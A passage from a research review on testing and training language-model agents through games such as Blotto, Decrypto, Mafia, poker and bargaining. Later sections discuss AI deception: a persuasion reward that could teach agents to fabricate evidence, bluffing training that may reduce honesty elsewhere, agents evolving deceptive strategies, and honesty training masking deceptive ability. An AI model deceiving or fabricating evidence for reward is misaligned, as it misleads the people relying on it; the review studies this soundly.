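Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down, before every offer, a concession and a demand to make in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. In one example, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for $7,000 for its old car. The seller then offered accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the exchange brought the agents no closer to a deal.

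Part of the sellers' generosity may come from the prompt, which also told both sides that making a deal was important and that they should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good. In TERMS-Bench, by contrast, knowing the opponent's hidden traits did help Claude Opus 4.7. That test involved a newer model, a single price and an opponent with fixed rules, and any of these could explain the different result.

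### A small network that wins at Blotto

One MindGames team, Team GB, built a Blotto player that contains no language model. According to *MINDGAMES*, the player is a network with about 6.8 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the small language models in the competition. Two language models served only as teachers. They proposed moves, and the team used simulated games to find the better ones. The team then trained a teacher on those choices, and the network learned to imitate that teacher before improving further through play. The network won 78.4% of 1,000 games.

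*MINDGAMES* does not name the opponents in those games. Its published margin of error, about one percentage point either way, is too narrow and should be about 2.5 points for 1,000 independent games. In a separate evaluation against language models, the network won 55.6% of games after learning from its teacher, which is less striking but still good for a program that cannot read.

If a network this small can win at Blotto, winning doesn't require a general understanding of other minds. The network does model opponents in a narrow statistical sense, because it keeps a 32-number summary of its opponent and learned in training to adjust quickly to the opponent's recent behaviour. Nobody has reported how many games it would win with this opponent modelling switched off.

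Whether this counts as theory of mind depends on the definition. Riemer and colleagues define the functional ability by the problem it solves, so an agent can have it without explicitly representing another mind. The network may meet that standard, and the simple learning program that beat most of their language models does meet it. The MindGames organisers' definition is stricter because it requires the agent to attribute beliefs to others, and a win at Blotto can't show that an agent does this.

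Repeated play can arguably still require a player to model its opponent. Suppose the opponent always tries to counter the player's last split. After the player sends 7-7-6, the opponent will send 8-8-4, so the player should send 9-6-5. An opponent that expects this will send 7-7-6 instead. To stay ahead, the player has to work out what the opponent has concluded from the player's earlier moves.

A program could learn such reactions by recording what usually follows each move, as the program in rock-paper-scissors did over 100 rounds. This is much harder in Blotto, where there are 231 ways to divide 20 units among three fields and a MindGames match has only nine rounds. Almost every situation is new, so a player needs some general idea of how opponents think, learned beforehand or worked out during the match.

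How well Blotto tests whether players model one another depends on the opponents. Riemer and colleagues propose measuring how much adaptation a game demands by taking the best reply to one randomly chosen opponent, playing it against another, and averaging the regret. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents that never change their move, the average regret is 1 point per round. It is also 1 in Blotto if each opponent always sends the same split, with 7-7-6, 9-6-5 and 8-8-4 equally likely, and the player chooses among those three. If every opponent sends 7-7-6, it is 0 because 8-8-4 is always the best reply.

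Real pools may be closer to the second case than the game's design suggests. In the MindGames finals, the top three Efficient agents gave very similar replies in Blotto, although the strict format accounts for some of that similarity. RLGaming also reported that its trained agents had settled on countering the particular splits they met in training.

### Changing the opponent and asking for beliefs

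A tester can expose a fixed strategy by switching opponents mid-match. Suppose the first opponent sends 7-7-6 in four rounds of Blotto and its replacement sends 9-6-5 in the remaining five. An agent that always sends 8-8-4 wins the first four rounds and loses the last five. An agent that starts with 8-8-4 and then picks a split that beats the opponent's previous one loses only the fifth round and wins the other eight. Regret in the rounds after the switch measures how fast an agent adapts.

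This design still can't show what the agent believes, because an agent can follow the rule "beat the last move" without any beliefs. Asking the agent to predict its opponent's move each round provides evidence of what it believes. The tester can then check whether the prediction was right, whether the agent's move was a good reply to the prediction, and whether it was a good reply to the opponent's actual move. Llama-2 70B would pass the first check and fail the other two.

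Asking an agent to predict another player's move can also change how it plays. To avoid this, a tester can ask a separate copy of the agent with the same history and keep the answer out of the game. Riemer and colleagues instead gave Mixtral its own predictions before it moved. In rock-paper-scissors, the predictions were right 92% of the time, yet the model gave up 0.64 points a round, no better than the 0.54 it gave up without them.

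### Clue games

It is harder to succeed in hint-giving games without considering the other player, and Riemer and colleagues recommend Codenames as a test. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a related board game that adds an eavesdropper.

In Decrypto, Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits, for example 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and the eavesdropper, Eve, then guess the code separately. Everyone sees the answer afterwards, so Eve gradually learns what kind of hint goes with each digit. Eve wins if she guesses correctly twice or Bob guesses wrong twice. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns.

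Alice needs hints that are clear to Bob, who knows the keywords, but obscure to Eve, who doesn't. Bob does best if he also considers what Alice thinks Eve has worked out, because that explains why Alice avoided the obvious hint. The game doesn't require arithmetic, board geometry or long memory, which rules out some other reasons a language model might fail.

Two players can coordinate without modelling each other. Lupu and colleagues wrote simple programs that choose and interpret hints using word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together. When the hint-giver and the guesser used the same embeddings, they coordinated almost flawlessly. When one used GloVe embeddings and the other Word2Vec, and the hint-giver could choose from more than 128 words per keyword, most games ended because the guesser misinterpreted a hint. Lupu and colleagues describe the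 matched pair as having perfect theory of mind, but neither program models its partner. They have the same word associations, as the paired copies in Game Arena's team games may, so a clue game tests modelling properly only when the partners differ.

The benchmark also includes three tests of belief during play. Two adapt an experiment in which a child finds pencils in a box meant for sweets and must say what they or another child first thought was inside.

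- **Own earlier belief.** Eve guesses the keywords. In a separate prompt, she learns the real keywords and must say what she thought they were before.
- **Another player's false belief.** Eve learns the real keywords and must say what a second eavesdropper, who hasn't seen them, would guess.
- **Perspective taking.** After giving her hints, Alice predicts Eve's guess.

An agent passes the weak version of the first two tests by naming anything other than the real keywords, and the strong version by reproducing its original guess. Passing the weak version proves little because any wrong words will do. Failing it is more informative, since it means the agent has credited an uninformed player with knowledge that player couldn't have. The strong test of an agent's own earlier belief differs from the children's version in that each prompt is independent, so the model has to reconstruct a guess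 it never made in that conversation.

Alice's prediction can be compared with the hints she chose. If she predicts that Eve will guess the code on nearly every turn, she may have forgotten that Eve can't see the keywords. If she really believes Eve will succeed, she should have chosen different hints.

Lupu and colleagues found that language models played worse than both people and the simple embedding programs. The models were much weaker at giving hints than at intercepting them, so Eve won most match-ups. The researchers therefore compared models by game length and type of mistake rather than by wins. On the belief tests, the leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse than older models. This is similar to the rock-paper-scissors result, where the DeepSeek reasoning model was poor at stating predictions. The belief-test result doesn't show that reasoning models are worse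 at using what they know about others, and the human comparison covers only ten full games.

### How much there is to model

Opponent modelling can help only if opponents differ in ways that a few games reveal. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) measured this using two games from *GLEE*, one about dividing a sum and one about agreeing on a price. They trained a predictor on 13 language models, then used it to forecast the decisions of 91 unfamiliar agents built for a university hackathon. These agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but had different prompts, control code and fallback rules.

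For each new agent, the predictor received up to 16 complete games. It combined the offers and other facts of the game, the conversation, and the internal state of a small language model (the observer) that had read the same public record. The table shows how well several versions of the predictor predicted whether an agent would accept an offer, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

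| Predictor, after 16 games | Dividing a sum | Agreeing on a price |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Without a marker showing which games were the agent's own | 0.779 | 0.817 |
| Without the observer's internal state | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Without the facts of the game | 0.778 | 0.615 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |

Removing the marker leaves the agent's games in the data but hides which games are the agent's. This lowered AUC by five points in the game of dividing a sum and by only one in the game of agreeing on a price. In the price game, most of the predictor's success came from the position and from how such agents generally behave. A player could therefore handle many of these opponents well by knowing the general pattern, without modeling each one. The true differences between agents may be larger, because the unmarked games still help the predictor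 a little, and agents running on unrelated models would probably vary more.

Gemini did worst in relative terms at predicting the size of an offer. When players divided a sum, its typical forecasts after 16 games were less accurate than always guessing the average. The full predictor's typical error on a $10,000 split was $473, compared with $552 without the observer.

The observer's internal state also predicted decisions better than the observer's answers did. A language model can therefore carry information about another agent that it doesn't report when asked, and tests that rely on stated beliefs may miss it. However, Shapira and colleagues needed a separate trained program to extract that information, so finding it isn't evidence that the model would use it when playing.

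## Training agents on the games

Researchers can also use the harness that ranks agents to train them, because every finished game has a result that software can use as a reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make text from rewarded games more likely and text from penalised games less likely. In self-play, the model trains against copies of itself, so it never runs out of games and its opponents improve as it does.

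### One model in both seats

SPIRAL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in June 2025, applies self-play to tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and SimpleNegotiation. One model plays both seats, with a prompt that specifies which seat it is in. The reward depends only on the final result. If the first player wins, everything it wrote during the game receives +1 and everything the second player wrote receives −1, including any good moves.

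One player's position is often easier to win from than the other's. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, so that its average reward is +0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. A likely win by the first player then gets the same reward as an unlikely win by the second. This averages out over many games but adds noise within a single batch. Subtracting a single average over both players wouldn't help, because their rewards always add up to zero.

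Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average, or baseline, for each seat $p$ in each game $G$, and subtract it from the reward $R_p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

The result $A_{G,p}$, called the advantage, replaces the raw reward when the program updates the weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p}\sum_{t \in T_p} A_{G,p}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p, G)\right]$$

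Here $T_p$ is the set of turns that seat $p$ played, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p, G)$ is the probability the model gave to $y_t$, the text it wrote on turn $t$. A positive advantage raises that probability and a negative one lowers it.

In the example, a win counts +0.6 in the first seat and +1.4 in the second, while a loss counts −1.4 in the first and −0.6 in the second. Unexpected results therefore change the model most. The published procedure, with $\alpha = 0.95$, updates the baseline before subtracting it, so the two wins count about +0.57 and +1.33.

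Without role baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its replies consisted of a bare move such as "bet". This happened after about 200 training steps according to the paper's introduction, but nearer 100 or 150 according to its detailed results. Average scores on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

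Liu and colleagues blame noisy updates. But in the 70–30 example, the baselines reduce the average squared size of the reward signal only from 1 to 0.84, a modest change for such a large effect. The seats in the real games may have been more lopsided than 70–30, or something else may have favoured short replies.

### From games to exams

Liu and colleagues trained each model for 400 steps and then tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involves games. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows average scores across the eight benchmarks.

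| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

The three models with large gains are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The other two had already been trained to follow instructions, and they gained far less. Self-play may therefore mostly teach a base model to reason step by step and finish with an answer, skills that ordinary training would also teach.

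Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's exam score to 43.4%, which was nearly all of the gain. The model probably didn't need much knowledge of poker for the exams. Liu and colleagues suggest that it learned general habits, such as working through cases one by one. GPT-4.1 found this habit in 72% of late game transcripts and 71% of maths solutions. But maths problems often call for working through cases anyway, so the similar percentages don't show that the habit came from the games.

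Exam scores don't measure bargaining or bluffing, and the evidence for better play is mixed. Liu and colleagues also had their 4-billion-parameter models play against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In SimpleNegotiation, the base model won 15.6% of games and the model trained on all three games won 33.2%, but an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 46.2%. Across six games, the instruction-tuned model scored 57.6%, nearly level with the game-trained model's 59.5%.

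One of the six, Truth and Deception, was not among the training games. The base model won 49.6% of its games there and the model trained on all three games won 84.0%, but a model trained only on tic-tac-toe won 79.9%. Since tic-tac-toe involves no bluffing, most of the improvement must have come from playing better in general.

### Whether any reward would have done

A 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues gives another reason to doubt the exam results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with random rewards, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate.

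Researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training prompts the model to retrieve answers it has memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another explanation is that clipping, a common rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of a piece of text, may strengthen habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The results also depend on the model being trained. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of training had different outcomes after receiving the same responses and random rewards.

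In SPIRAL, the choice of opponent mattered, which is hard to explain if any reward would have worked. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random, and training against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave smaller gains than self-play. Octothinker, which belongs to the Llama family, gained 8.0 points from self-play and only 1.2 from imitation, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer maths test, whereas self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on it from 6.2% to 13.3%.

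None of these is quite the right control, which would keep the self-play games but pick each winner by a coin toss. A random opponent doesn't make the reward random, because the model still has to make legal moves to win, and it can beat such an opponent without thinking much. The coin-toss control matters here because SPIRAL's settings include clipping, one of the suspected causes of gains from random rewards. Random rewards probably don't explain the whole gain, but the games may still have drawn out abilities that the base models already had.

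Liu and colleagues also note that the model trained against Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, which they interpret as learning to exploit one opponent. General improvement would produce the same rise, so the model's smaller gains on the exams are better evidence that it had learned something narrow.

### Learning to bargain

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained models to bargain. A buyer and a seller each have a secret reservation price, and they have up to ten rounds to agree. In half of the test negotiations, no price suits both sides, so the right result is no deal.

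Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then trained by reinforcement learning while bargaining against GPT-4.1. The researchers chose a fixed opponent because two models that learn together can settle into a degenerate pattern. They tested the trained models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

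| Measure | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate when a deal was possible | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's irrational deals when no price suited both | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
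| | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and this carried over to the new opponent. When the 8B buyer had a low reservation price, which usually left little surplus to share, its share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. But the 14B seller lost half its deals with GPT-4.1 by holding out. After imitation, it took at most about 68% of the surplus in completed deals. With a deal rate of 49.3%, that was no more than 34% of the available surplus, less than the 38% it took before any training.

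Reinforcement then undid most of what imitation had taught. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{parsing}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{constraints}} + R_{\text{utility}}$$

The first two terms reward readable, working commands. The third penalises inconsistency, such as accepting an offer worse than one the model has already refused. The last, $R_{\text{utility}}$, is the model's share of the surplus, or zero if it gets none. Suppose a seller's cost is 80 and the buyer will pay at most 70. The seller gets $R_{\text{utility}} = 0$ whether it walks away or sells at 70 for a loss of 10, so it has no incentive to refuse the sale. The researchers recommend an explicit penalty for losses.

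This explains the irrational deals better than it explains the lost surplus. After imitation, the 8B buyer closed 69.8% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and took 40.8% of the surplus in each, or 28.5% overall. After reinforcement it took 20.4% of each, so it would have done worse even if it had closed every possible deal. Reinforcement had lowered the quantity that $R_{\text{utility}}$ rewards. The other reward terms, worth up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points, may have had too much influence, since a short negotiation offers fewer chances to write a faulty command or make an inconsistent offer.

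### Rewarding messages that change minds

In a hidden-role game, a single reward at the end gives even less guidance, because a useful accusation may be one of dozens of messages in a game the team loses. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) reward each message separately in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their game is based on *Among Us*, and they study it from the side of the crew members, who have to find the one impostor.

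When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice and then everyone votes. Before the discussion and after every message, the harness asks each crew member whom they would vote for if they had to decide at once. These answers do not affect the game, but they provide two training signals:

1. For listening, the program trains each crew member to name the real impostor after every message.
2. For speaking, it rewards a message that makes the other crew members more confident about the real impostor.

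Suppose three listeners assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the true impostor being the impostor. Another player then reports seeing the impostor next to the body, and the probabilities become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The speaker earns a reward for the total rise of 0.4. A message that turns the listeners against an innocent player lowers the reward.

Crews trained this way won about twice as often as crews trained with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times their size. Without any examples of human play, they learned to accuse suspects directly and offer evidence. The method only works if the impostor's identity is known during training, which is easy in a game but rarely possible when people disagree about whom to trust.

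The speaking reward also depends on whether a message persuades, not on whether it is true. A crew member who invents a sighting of the real impostor gets the same reward as one who saw the impostor. The crew could therefore learn to fabricate evidence for a correct conclusion, even though the game intends only the impostor to deceive.

### Lessons from the MindGames teams

The MindGames teams had little time to train agents that would face many unknown opponents in several games. *MINDGAMES* concludes from their reports that choosing training data carefully worked better than using large amounts of it. The Odyssean team had GPT-5 score example moves from 0 to 5 and kept only those with a 5, discarding about 80%. Training on the remaining 2,845 examples produced stronger agents than training on the full collection, although *MINDGAMES* gives no win rates for this comparison.

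In2AI, whose 8-billion-parameter model finished first in both Generalization divisions, filtered its reinforcement-learning data. When a Codenames spymaster gave a legal clue but the operative's reply was unreadable, In2AI left the clue out of training because its quality couldn't be judged, but kept the reply and penalised it. In Blotto, the reward also reflected the fraction of rounds won, so narrow and heavy losses earned different rewards.

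RLGaming tested how memory and training interact in Secret Mafia, using Qwen3-8B. Its agent won 21.7% of games at first and 25.0% with a better prompt. The team then added a memory of past statements and a running guess at each player's role, and the win rate fell to 16.7%. After fine-tuning on more than 10,000 examples from a stronger model, an agent with the same design won 45.0% of games.

All four percentages are consistent with 60 games per version, which would mean 13, 15, 10 and 27 wins. If that was the sample, the drop from 15 wins to 10 could easily be luck, but the rise to 27 is unlikely to be. The drop is more believable because Tungsten's untrained 8B model also played worse with a memory. RLGaming did not report results for a fine-tuned agent without the memory, so fine-tuning may have produced the whole improvement. The lesson may also apply only to small models, since a similar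 structure helped the team's GPT-5-nano agent without any training.

RLGaming's fine-tuned agents for the Generalization games overfitted to familiar splits in Blotto and tended to always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The team had trained them by imitation, partly on examples from programs written to defect, so the agents did not learn to defect through reward.

A team called DeceptionNet tried self-play for Secret Mafia and gave it up. Its agents began to choose invalid targets, and most decisions had no clear reward. The language model that wrote the messages also sometimes leaked roles, so the agents learned from clues that a competent opponent would never give. Performance kept falling below that of the version trained only by imitation, so the team entered that version instead.

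### Why self-play is safer in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfect strategy guarantees a minimum average result against every opponent. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player can win an average of at least 1/18 of a chip per hand against any opponent by bluffing and calling at the right rates. If self-play leads a model to such a strategy, the guarantee holds against other opponents even though the model has only played against itself.

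Self-play doesn't always make a model stronger overall. In Blotto, a model that keeps learning to beat its latest copy may go from splitting its troops 7-7-6 to 8-8-4, then to 9-6-5 and back to 7-7-6. SPIRAL's model won 51% to 52% of games against its own copy from 16 steps earlier, which is consistent with either slow progress or this kind of cycling.

Mixed-motive games have no such guarantee even for perfect players, because the best strategy depends on what the other players usually do. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, three copies of an agent that always cooperate finish with 30 points each, and three that always defect finish with 10. Tied leaders share the win, so every copy gets a reward of +1 in both cases. Once all the copies defect, one that starts cooperating alone falls behind and gets −1. Self-play can therefore get stuck on constant defection. Using points as the reward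 would distinguish 30 from 10, but self-play could still get stuck because a lone cooperator would still lose points.

A model trained this way may do badly against strangers. If the other two players cooperate with each other and defect against the model, they each earn 4 points a round, while the model, which always defects, earns 2.

SPIRAL avoids the problem in SimpleNegotiation by using zero-sum scoring, but two perfect players would then have no reason to trade.

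In2AI trained its model against other models instead of using self-play. The first opponent was gpt-oss-120B, prompted to be aggressive, cooperative, unpredictable or analytical. In2AI later added GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B, and kept the earlier opponents in the pool so that the model wouldn't forget how to play them. Varied opponents reduce overfitting but don't eliminate it, and Odyssean found that training against many at once was less stable.

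### Whether training to bluff makes models less honest elsewhere

There is little direct evidence on whether training a model to win bluffing games affects its honesty in tasks unrelated to games. A proper test would measure that honesty after the training, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their poker-trained models on exams and other games but not on honesty.

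*Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trains a model to play Werewolf, acknowledges that models could learn sophisticated deception from such training and says that these abilities should stay confined to games. It also describes bluffing in games as fundamentally different from real-world deception, because the players accept it. That is a good reason not to blame a player for bluffing, but it doesn't show whether a model trained this way will limit its bluffing to games. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) says that broader uses of its agent would need additional safeguards.

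The closest evidence comes from *Evolving Deception* (2026), in which competing agents revised their strategies to win more often. Agents given no instruction about honesty gradually became more deceptive. Agents guided towards honesty could also win, but their strategies transferred less well to other competitive settings than deceptive strategies did. All these settings rewarded winning, so the results don't show that such an agent would deceive a user who asked it for help.

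*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept a file of written lessons from its own games, including elaborate strategies for deceiving others. Deleting the file should remove the lessons, whereas lessons trained into the weights can't be removed this way. But anyone could copy the file into another prompt, and the researchers warn that the same procedure could produce deceptive prompts for use outside games.

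Training in one area can affect behaviour in others. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, up from none, according to a summary in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026). The comparison with games is loose, because insecure code harms a user who doesn't expect it, while Mafia players all expect lies. A model might learn quite different lessons from the two.

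Honesty training carries over into strategic settings. *When Agents Collude* (2026) found that general honesty fine-tuning reduced strategic deception in situations not seen in training. In *Four Bridges* (2026), models deceived one another in a game without being told to, and two honesty methods developed for other purposes reduced this deception. One of them adjusts the model's internal activations, and stronger adjustment produced less deception. Game play and ordinary honesty therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms, so training on games could plausibly affect honesty elsewhere. *Four Bridges* also conjectures that reinforcement learning may encourage deception wherever it is rewarded.

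Several MindGames teams found their models reluctant to lie as mafia, so training that rewards mafia wins would work against that reluctance. To test whether such training also makes a model less honest outside the game, researchers could train one copy as mafia and another for just as long on Codenames, then compare both with the original on honesty tests that involve no game. The Codenames copy is needed as a control because any further training can weaken a model's earlier training in honesty, even if the new task involves no lying.

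## Whether game results carry over to behaviour elsewhere

A model's rating for bargaining or bluffing in a game matters elsewhere only if it reflects a trait that the model also shows outside the game. If it does, games that supposedly need the same skill should rank models in much the same order, and that order should differ from a ranking by general ability. The rating should also help predict how a model treats people outside games. Researchers have published far more data on rankings than on these predictions.

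### Agreement between social games

Plomecka and colleagues publish separate ratings for each Game Arena game, which makes it possible to check how far the games agree. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same $n$ models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Across 39 models, the correlation between bargaining and the Coin Game is 0.54. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks 6th in bargaining and 35th in the Coin Game, and it alone accounts for almost a fifth of the sum of squared rank differences used to calculate that correlation.

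The expert raters scored bargaining, poker, Word Association and the Coin Game at about 4 out of 5 for social reasoning, and chess at 0.67. The table shows correlations calculated from the published ratings, with the number of models in brackets.

| | Poker | Word Association | Coin Game | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.39 (28) | 0.70 (37) | 0.54 (39) | 0.62 (39) |
| Poker | – | 0.43 (26) | 0.23 (28) | 0.34 (28) |
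| Word Association | | – | 0.74 (37) | 0.79 (37) |
| Coin Game | | | – | 0.72 (39) |

Results in the four social games correlate at about 0.5 on average with one another and about 0.6 with chess. If the social games drew on a common ability that chess doesn't need, the first figure would be higher than the second. Poker lowers both averages, partly because Gemini 3.5 Flash, sixth at chess, came last at poker by a wide margin. Without poker, the averages are 0.66 among the social games and 0.71 with chess.

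With so few models, each figure could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2, so small differences between them mean little. Modest agreement is also not limited to social games, since chess and checkers ratings correlate at only 0.66. But these ratings give no sign of a separate social skill, since a model's chess rating predicts its rank in Word Association at least as well as its bargaining rating does.

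No such figure can be computed for the hidden-role games. Game Arena's combined leaderboard doesn't include a hidden-role game. In *MINDGAMES*, the top-three lists for Secret Mafia and for the other three games share only one team in each division, and that team entered different agents in the two tracks.

Results are even less consistent across tests of persuasion. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it argues for a deliberately wrong answer in a debate with two other models. Seven models came first in at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1, which won two, came last in another.

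Eight of the tests gave repeatable scores, and their average rank correlation was 0.25. Random noise explains little of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues correct for noise by dividing each correlation by $\sqrt{r_a r_b}$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ measure how well each test agrees with itself when its items are split in half. Even if both values were 0.80, the lowest that counted as repeatable, a correlation of 0.25 would rise only to 0.31. Two measures of the same ability should reach about 0.7.

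Results on the tests that called for honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but results on those that called for manipulation agreed neither with these nor among themselves. This shows that tests with the same name can measure quite different things. The researchers left out social-deduction games because a model's result depends on which other models are playing, so the study provides no direct evidence on Mafia or Werewolf.

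### Social skill and general capability

A social ranking may also agree with another test because both follow general capability. *AI GameStore* (2026), which evaluates models on games made for people, reports that its social reasoning ranking correlates at 0.82 with MMToM-QA, a test of theory of mind. Its overall ranking correlates at 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. When one general ability separates the models so clearly, almost any two rankings of them will agree, so the 0.82 correlation may not reflect social reasoning in particular. These figures also come from only seven models. A better check would test whether the social ranking agrees more closely with MMToM-QA than with a test of physical reasoning.

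*Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) reports that total scores on its benchmark, which is modelled on the television series *Squid Game*, correlate at only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena. The researchers suggest that dynamic and static abilities may be largely separate. But unreliable scores can also produce a low correlation, and one level of the benchmark requires models to write code, so the low correlation is not evidence that the benchmark measures social skill.

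The best evidence that games measure something beyond general capability comes from card games that no model had seen before. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate two-player betting games, then held a tournament of twelve models on 50 of them. The tournament leaderboard predicted how models would do in six other games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. It predicted these results better than a general-capability leaderboard did, and it still improved the predictions after the researchers controlled for general capability.

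Strategic skill seems to carry over from some games to others. The six further games ran on the same software as the original 50, so some of what carried over may be skill at reading that kind of rulebook. The tournament games were also zero-sum and had no conversation, so they are weak evidence about persuasion or trust.

New flagship models usually do well, but newer models don't always beat older ones. In the *GENSTRAT* tournament, GPT-6 Astra came first with an estimated strength of +0.72 chips a game, but the older GPT-5.4 was close enough, at +0.64, that their order is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1 tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Game Arena's combined leaderboard, the small GPT-6 Luna came last, well below the much older o3.

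GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 430 points in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower games. It also leads in the Game Arena ratings, by 73 points in bargaining, 88 in poker, 109 in the Coin Game, 199 in Word Association and 1,386 in chess. These gaps aren't strictly comparable, because luck plays a larger part in some games than in others. Still, one would expect a model that had improved at nearly everything to have a large lead in a game of deception, so Astra's lead there doesn't show any special gain in deceiving.

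### Ability and inclination

If a game does measure skill at deception, a model that lies well as a werewolf has shown that it can lie, but the rules gave it that role and made lying the way to win. The same model may be a villager in the next game and try to expose liars. For this reason, Cui and colleagues describe the wolves' talk as strategic communication that the role prescribes. On this view, a high rating as a werewolf is no more evidence of dishonesty than bluffing well at poker is evidence of cheating in business.

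The usual reply is that ability limits the harm that a dishonest inclination could do. Let $a$ be the chance that a model tries to deceive someone when it would gain by doing so, and $s$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. Then

$$P(\text{successful deception}) = a \times s$$

If a model's attempts to deceive succeed with probability $s = 0.05$, it would succeed only 5% of the time even if it always tried. Low ability would therefore be reassuring even if the model were inclined to deceive. If its ability were high, there would be reason to examine that inclination.

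This argument depends on measuring $s$ properly, and honesty training can interfere with that measurement. Several MindGames teams found their models reluctant to lie as mafia. Suppose a reluctant model lies in 20% of the situations where lying would help, and others believe 60% of its lies. It will deceive someone in 12% of those situations. Taking 12% as the limit of its ability would underestimate that ability by a factor of five, and a different prompt or further training might remove the reluctance.

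Dementaviciute and colleagues found that their persuasion scores reflected both ability and willingness. They scored a refusal as zero because a refused attempt persuades nobody. Most refusals came in the manipulation tests, and the more capable models often refused. Counting refusals as zero lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Reporting scores with and without refusals would show both how a model behaves as released and how well it persuades when it is willing, which would make it much easier to tell a weak persuader from an unwilling one.

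The limit can also fail because listeners outside the game may be less suspicious. Mafia players know that somebody is lying and look for signs of it. Cui and colleagues cite truth-default theory, which holds that people tend to accept what they hear as honest unless something makes them suspicious. A lie that fails in Mafia might therefore succeed with a customer who has no reason to doubt it.

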